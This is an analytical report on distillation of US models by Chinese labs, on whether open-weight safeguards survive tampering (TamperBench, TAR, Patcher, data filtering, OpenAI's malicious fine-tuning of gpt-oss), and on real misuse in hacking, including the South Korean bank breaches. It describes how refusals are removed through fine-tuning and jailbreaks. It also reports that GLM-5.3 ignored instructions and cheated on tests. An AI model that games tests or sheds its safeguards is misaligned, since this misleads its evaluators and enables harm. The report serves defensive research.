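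| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 115 billion | 15.5 trillion (Kimi K2) | 0.7% |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 28.5 trillion (GLM-5) | 0.06% |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 61 billion | 33 trillion (V4 Pro) | 0.2% |

The comparison models are only stand-ins. For example, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's outputs for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the table uses the older Qwen3.

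The length of an exchange is the biggest uncertainty. At 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's share would fall to 0.4%. At 20,000, it would rise to about 8%, and no other company in the table would go much above 3%. The agencies' statement that Z.ai took "billions of tokens" from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is consistent with an estimate of 17 billion.

The exchanges Anthropic counted may not all have produced training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but how many is unknown. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering, and some accounts in its network carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, some of its counts cover just two or three weeks, and none include what the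 companies took from OpenAI or Google.

### Why a small share can still matter

These volumes are far too small to replace pretraining, but fine-tuning needs much less data. DeepSeek turned ordinary Qwen and Llama models into strong reasoners with 800,000 samples, about 4.3 billion tokens. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about 16 times that number. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the 800,000, which supports the sceptics who thought the February figures were too small to explain its progress. Its July count is much harder to dismiss as too small.

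Muennighoff and colleagues showed that far fewer examples can be enough, and a student model does not improve in proportion to the amount of data collected. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Token counts also miss some of the ways a teacher model can help. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as the scorer in reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. A grade may take only a few tokens, but it determines which of the student model's own long answers the training reinforces. A program can check whether a mathematics answer is right, but grading a legal memo or a research plan requires good judgment, which a stronger model can provide.

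GLM-5.3 may be the clearest case. Z.ai says the model improved only through training after pretraining. Anthropic says that before the release, Z.ai's researchers wrote hacking challenges, collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. If so, distillation contributed to the stage of training that improved GLM-5.3, and it did so in hacking, where capabilities can be dangerous. Anthropic's account doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from those solutions and how much from Z.ai's own reinforcement learning.

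There is also good evidence that Chinese developers can make progress without a teacher model. R1-Zero's gains in mathematics came from reinforcement learning alone, and DeepSeek could not have copied V3's compute-saving design from another model's answers. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers time and computation on reasoning, coding and agent tasks, and more in 2026 than in 2024, but it does not explain how they pretrained large models so cheaply.

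### What the autumn countermeasures did

If distillation matters a great deal, blocking it should slow Chinese developers. American companies began testing this in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic's API gives customers Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form, but distillers had found ways to recover it. For several models, the company restricted how accounts opened from 31 August onwards can reuse that reasoning, and for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applied the restriction to all API accounts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some legitimate software needs changes as a result. Developers can avoid errors by dropping the affected reasoning, but the model may then use many more tokens.

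On 12 October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The company also expressed this reduction as distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

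Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it detects. If some distillers moved to accounts that look more like ordinary customers, the true reduction is smaller than the measured one. Even a large reduction may leave enough tokens for distillation. Cutting the estimated 755 billion tokens for Alibaba by 90 to 99% would leave between 8 and 76 billion, more than DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

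Distillers can also change targets. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable because of its safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Constantin (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to copy. Defences are therefore less effective when one company adopts them than when the whole industry does.

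As another defence, the September advisory recommended giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A distiller who doesn't notice will train on poor data. But an honest customer mistaken for a distiller would also get worse answers, with no way to find out or appeal. The agencies did advise companies to inform legitimate safety researchers of any such changes.

### Why GLM-5.5 is late

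Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date, two people told Reuters. One of them partly blamed better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot also told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed that company's work.

These are the first reports that link the countermeasures to a delayed model, and they come from people close to the companies rather than from American competitors. But they rest on very few anonymous sources, and "partly" could mean anything from a few days to most of the delay. A company might also rather blame American restrictions than its own mistakes for a late product.

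The model's size is another plausible cause. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the GLM-5 base that Z.ai has used since early 2026. Training a much larger model takes more chips, and more can go wrong. Z.ai may also have set an optimistic date.

Chips are a bigger problem for Moonshot, which rents computing power abroad. The Information reported that access to Nvidia chips outside China was crucial to developing Kimi K3 (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this access. If Moonshot lost it completely, its major models could come a year or more apart instead of six months, which would push Kimi K4 to around mid-2027.

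The rule can't explain much of GLM-5.5's missed November date, because it took effect only a week before Reuters reported the delay. At that point, Z.ai hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, and one source said the rule could delay this until early 2027 or later. If GLM-5.5 comes out in March, it will be very hard to separate the effects of the rule and the safeguards.

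Other Chinese developers kept releasing models through the autumn, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These releases are only weak evidence against the importance of distillation, since both companies could have trained the models on data they had collected before the defences improved.

### What would settle the question

Training records would provide the most direct answer, because a developer normally knows where its fine-tuning data came from. With those records, an auditor could train two copies of the same base model, one with the American outputs and one without, and compare them on private tests. Chinese companies have little reason to allow this, because the records might be evidence against them.

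American developers could run a similar experiment by training copies of an open Chinese base model on 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million answers from their own models, then publishing the scores. The results would show how much a campaign of a given size could contribute, but not how much any particular company used.

The pace of releases in 2027 will also help show how much Chinese developers relied on distillation, especially if researchers compare companies that face different obstacles. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips, while Moonshot depends on rented Nvidia chips. If Moonshot falls behind while Z.ai recovers, chips are probably the main constraint. If both slow down, mainly in the coding and agent skills they allegedly took from Claude, reduced distillation is the more likely cause.

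Tencent would be a useful comparison because neither Anthropic nor the US agencies named it for distillation, and its Hy4 ranked second among open-weight models on one index in November. If distillation has been the main source of Chinese progress, Tencent should now gain on the companies that can no longer distill, unless it was also distilling undetected.

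## Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

A developer can protect a model by running filters and monitoring on its own servers, training the model to refuse harmful requests, or keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. The downloaded model still has its refusals and gaps in knowledge, but users can try to train the refusals away or fill the gaps.

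Some developers publish a filter alongside their model. This helps companies that want to host the model responsibly, but anyone running the weights can switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

### Why trained refusals are shallow

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining. Safety training comes later, uses far less data and mostly changes how the model responds. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. A model that refuses a dangerous question may therefore still contain the answer, and further training only has to remove the refusal.

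A small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards. In one experiment, training on ten harmful examples was enough to make a model answer harmful requests. A company can also weaken refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Many users don't need to train a model themselves, because others have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled, according to Casper and colleagues.

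*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It subjected 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some innocent. For each pairing of model and tampering method, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they met harmful requests.

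All 21 models failed, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences. The most effective attack pushed every model above 0.74. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller trial, where a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93.

The limit on lost ability makes these results more worrying. Without it, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be much use. One such attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. However, the grader judged how convincing an answer was, not whether its instructions would work.

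### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During safety training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy would still behave safely.

TAR did poorly when other researchers tested it. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR version of Llama 3 scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model under the worst attack, but got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. When they applied TAR to three models themselves, it lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

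One reason for TAR's weakness may be that it simulates a new attack for every update to the model. This is so expensive that the simulated attacks have to be short. A newer method called Patcher, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates one longer attack of 300 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. It records how far the attack moved the weights and reuses that shift for the next 1,000 defensive steps. In those steps, the model learns to minimise

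loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the shift the attack caused, and L for the model's error in predicting safe answers. The first term keeps the model safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe as released. The researchers set α to 0.5 so that the two terms count equally. They repeated the cycle 15 times because a model trained to resist one attack may still be vulnerable to others.

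Patcher was tested mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of 250 harmful requests that each version answered after an attack of 2,000 steps.

| Source of the attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | TAR | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection Patcher trained against | 56.0 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| A second collection | 70.4 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
| A third collection | 76.1 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

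Patcher works well against data like that used in its training, but against the third collection its advantage over ordinary safety training shrinks to less than five percentage points. It also gets weaker as the attacker's dataset grows. Both weaknesses matter because a real attacker chooses the data and the amount. Patcher takes 1.5 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, which is manageable, but nobody has shown that it works on a model close to the size of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

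An attacker can also keep training the model for longer than the defender planned. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode as training continues. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

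### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker can't bring back an ability that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a list of risky biology vocabulary. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small language model then sorted the rest into risky documents and harmless biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document the word search had caught, which was 8 to 9% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

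The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. On the standard set of questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the other defences in the study. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics.

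The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Good data is harder to get than computing time. The research project that produced the attack data had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. But they don't know how much data an attacker would need, and a larger model might learn the same material from fewer examples.

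Filtering's main weakness is that a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the summary. An agent with web search could find such papers by itself. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no defence or combination of defences worked when attackers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

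O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds less. That is fair for a single fact in a single paper, but less reassuring if the model can choose among hundreds of papers, combine them and work out why an experiment failed. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and if the same is true of models, filtering would still help. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

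Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Hacking may be harder to filter than biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

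The researchers also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

Most developers test the model they are about to publish, but an attacker may use a modified version. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers made the most dangerous versions they could and tested them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

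They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and lost no general ability. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

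OpenAI tested whether either version would reach the level its safety policy calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the modified models with o3, a closed OpenAI model the company had judged to be below that level. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version improved little and stayed below o3. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

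The second comparison was with models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The biology version was generally the strongest, but usually by a small margin. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one of the other open models matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk.

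OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. But the test may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve, because the researchers had fairly little training data and gave the models only simple tools. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which is also an obvious way to supply knowledge a model lacks.

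The study gives a less encouraging result for filtering than *Deep Ignorance* does. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. A model may still learn most of what a large dataset contains from half of it, whereas in *Deep Ignorance* O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant text. Developers who say they filter their data would therefore need to report how much they removed and test the model's remaining knowledge.

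OpenAI's conclusion about added risk also depended on a comparison with the open models available in August 2025, and every strong release since then has raised that baseline. Wallace and colleagues accept that small increases in risk can add up until a model reaches "High", so they advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

The comparison with o3 is also out of date. By June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model about eight months newer than o3. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology since July 2025. A model's overall ability may not match its ability in biology, but a developer releasing a model like GLM-5.2 can't assume that a modified version would stay below the "High" threshold just because gpt-oss did. The result for gpt-oss itself could also change, since attackers can apply better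 training methods and tools to old weights.

### The safeguards GLM-5.2 ships with

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, without trying to remove its refusals. The model refused most openly malicious hacking questions but was willing to build exploits, possibly because of how the requests were worded. Each of the 30 questions stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose, while the ten exploit tasks did not. If GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to stated intent, an attacker can get a good deal of help by leaving out the harmful purpose.

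In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones. Public jailbreaks didn't make it much more dangerous in either field, and they often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded the biology answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so the test can't show how useful the answers would be to someone making a weapon.

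CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can also remove its refusals. The refusals still deter casual users and companies that host the model unchanged. Z.ai has promised "safety hardening" for GLM-5.4 before it publishes the weights. If this is only more refusal training, it is unlikely to stop anyone willing to modify the model.

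### What researchers still don't know how to do

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, which the table groups by the stage at which they arise.

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter accurately across languages, images and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Training | How to remove knowledge durably; how to replace dangerous knowledge with false beliefs without side effects; how to stop models using harmful information they look up |
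| Testing modified models | How to build rigorous shared tests; which modifications to include; how to find the strongest attacks and defences without trying everything; how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | How to stop users copying the withheld part of a model; how to make partly withheld models fast and cheap enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models after release | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to work out which model another came from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

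In a staged release, a developer could let users download part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers. It could then watch how people use the model before deciding whether to publish everything. But the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, would help investigators trace a harmful version to its source, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can erase them.

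Developers report little work on most of these problems. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, as of October. The documentation for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, though sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing modified versions. The other developers may have done such work without publishing it.

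### What would count as a safeguard that holds

Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make tampering too difficult or expensive for the attackers they are worried about. A claim that a safeguard holds therefore means little unless it specifies which attackers.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a defence called Booster. Against a weak attack with few steps and few harmful examples, a tuned version cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, none of the tuned versions of Booster or TAR got the score below 0.82 on any model. Booster might keep a company from weakening its model's safeguards by accident, but it wouldn't stop someone who was trying to remove them.

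Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they are assuming before they run their tests, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder for developers to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

The most convincing evidence would come from testers who didn't invent the defence and who chose their attacks after it was finished. They would use several sources of data, let the model search the web, and combine attacks, since combinations defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. They would also check that the model had kept its ordinary abilities, and report how much money, time and expertise each attack took, as well as how many training steps.

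A developer might claim that a group with $50,000, six months and no training in biology could not restore the knowledge filtered out of its model. Independent testers could try under the same limits, and a success would disprove the claim. Repeated failures would support it without proving it, and testers would have to try again as attacks got cheaper. Even if the claim were true, the filtering would do little to reduce the danger if the same group could download an equally capable unfiltered model.

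## What misuse the evidence shows

Determined users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the harm it can do depends mostly on its abilities and on who uses it. Testers have measured these abilities most closely in hacking, where the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months in 2026. Investigators have found that attackers used open-weight models in several real cases. In the best-documented one, though, the attacker probably used a DeepSeek model through a reseller, and so did not need to download the weights.

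### How well open models hack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models' hacking ability in two ways. It gives them short tasks that need a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually require someone with ten years' experience. It also puts models in cyber ranges, simulated networks where they must plan and carry out a long attack without help.

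In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the tasks were at expert level, so the comparison is weakest at that level.

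The gap was wider on the ranges. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of what it was doing in a long task. Both gaps were still mostly shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

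One of these ranges, called "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Nobody is defending the network, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through it.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used the same range to test Kimi K3 in July. In their joint assessment, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so a model that reaches step 17 has done much less than half the work.

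K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had managed six and seven out of ten. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

The agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once given initial access. They tested the American models with their service-level safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what an ordinary criminal can get from K3 and from a closed model may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

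Price also affects what attackers can do. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt on a range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if V4 Pro sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

Epoch AI stresses that finding a flaw in software is a different skill from building a working attack on it (an exploit). Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws and delayed releasing its weights because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In Z.ai's own tests, the model matched Anthropic's best at finding flaws but was clearly behind at exploiting them.

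Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The table also includes results for two older Anthropic models, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). A dash marks a missing score.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% | – | – |
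| ExploitBench | Progress towards a full exploit | 54.4% | 78.0% | – | – |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Number of working exploits | 105 | 181 | 157 | 15 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Number of working exploits | 130 | 247 | – | – |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws that Google has already fixed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model receives the flawed version and the fix, and a program checks which of 16 abilities its attack gains, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker wants. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is an average across these abilities, not the share of exploits it completed.

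In July, K3 scored 32% on the same benchmark and never reached the final stage, while the best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Z.ai counted everything GLM-5.3 achieved over three rounds, which raises its score, so its 54.4% may not be directly comparable with K3's 32%.

ExploitGym covers 898 flaws, since fixed, in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. If Z.ai counted successes the same way as Cheng and colleagues, then in two hours GLM-5.3 built two-thirds as many exploits as Mythos Preview and seven times as many as Opus 4.6. The time limit favours models running on fast servers. In the standard version of the test, the testers also switch off some protections that real software uses.

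The House committees' report cites a comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview by an unnamed American developer. That developer is Anthropic, which published the comparison on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

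The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee call GLM-5.3's exploit-building "comparable" to Mythos Preview's. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) uses the more cautious "nears", which fits the ExploitGym numbers better. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but twelve days earlier CAISI had independently called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

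The House chairmen also say it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. But in October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index that combines hacking tests. Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure, since a model can be closer to the frontier in building exploits than in hacking generally. The lag also depends on the starting date, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 more than four months after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, but about six months after Anthropic's own staff could use it.

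GLM-5.3's scores may also include some successes that reflect little hacking skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that in separate tests the model ignored instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. Cheating makes a benchmark score harder to interpret, but an attacker may not care how a model gets in. On ExploitGym, 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 break-ins did not use the flaw the testers had intended.

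The most worrying result concerns the browser Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. A browser exploit is only part of a full attack, but $1,000 is a small sum for a criminal group. Software developers can reduce the danger by releasing updates sooner after publishing a fix.

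### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, and calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank said the attack affected about 25,000 of its customers and exposed details such as their incomes and loan limits.

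CrowdStrike found computers that the attacker had used (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The attacker had relied on ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automates penetration tests. According to Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), ARTEX can scan for weaknesses and work out routes of attack, which may make attacks faster and let one person target more organisations.

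ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also ran GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). If so, the model ran on someone else's servers, where a provider could in principle have noticed the attack and closed the account. The reseller might have used a company that hosts the public weights or passed requests on to DeepSeek's own service. In the second case, the attacker could have done the same even if DeepSeek had kept the weights closed.

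The attacker's use of Grok suggests a closed model could have done at least some of the work. DeepSeek's low prices and any weaknesses in its safeguards probably attracted the attacker, but a closed model can have both. Open weights did give the attacker a fallback, because nobody could have cut off access to V4.1-Flash everywhere.

It is also unclear how much the attacker needed AI. President Lee Jae Myung said AI now lets people hack easily "even without specialized skills", but investigators have not established how skilled this attacker was. Files on the attacker's computers include a draft CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, as The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) also reported. The attacker first entered a birth date that would make the person 19, so the CV may be fictional. The head of South Korea's Financial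 Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". An attacker with older tools might therefore have got into some of the same systems, though perhaps more slowly.

The House chairmen call the breaches an "early warning" about Chinese open-weight models. The breaches are good evidence that criminals can use such a model to run serious attacks, but much weaker evidence that withholding the weights would have prevented these attacks.

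### Other attacks

In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described spies who used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" in its names for groups it links to China. A Chinese state group would have little trouble getting DeepSeek's models even if the public could not download them.

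The security company Deepwatch described another campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers, who attacked government systems, suppliers and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can also run other companies' models, to carry out commands.

In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so its use doesn't prove that an open-weight model was involved. The Deepwatch and Dream reports both mention Taiwan and may describe the same campaign, so they can't be counted as separate incidents without checking.

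Openness probably mattered more to Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that the group had experimented with language models on its own machines. The group has also sent victims polished documents about finance and cryptocurrency that Genians believes AI wrote. Many closed models could write such documents, but a local model requires no account, and no provider can monitor its use. Genians' evidence shows that Kimsuky experimented with local models but doesn't establish that they helped the group break into anything.

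Ordinary criminals are also interested in open-weight models. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. A ransomware analyst told Axios that criminals could now build their own phishing and fraud tools instead of buying them from other criminals. In the same article, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was not very good, and that most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI to expand their operations greatly.

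Attackers also use closed models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking and disrupted a Russian-aligned campaign that used its models. Open weights add less danger when a closed model can do the same job. They add the most when a closed provider refuses or bans someone who then finishes the job with a downloaded model. None of these reports documents such a case, but an attacker who did this would leave few traces.

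### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from tests and experiments. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing a group that can use it with a group that has only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran one with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks that represent the main steps in making a virus. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

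This result is reassuring about the chatbots of mid-2025, because a lack of practical skill seems to have held most people back. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The result also may not hold for later models, or for people who already have laboratory training.

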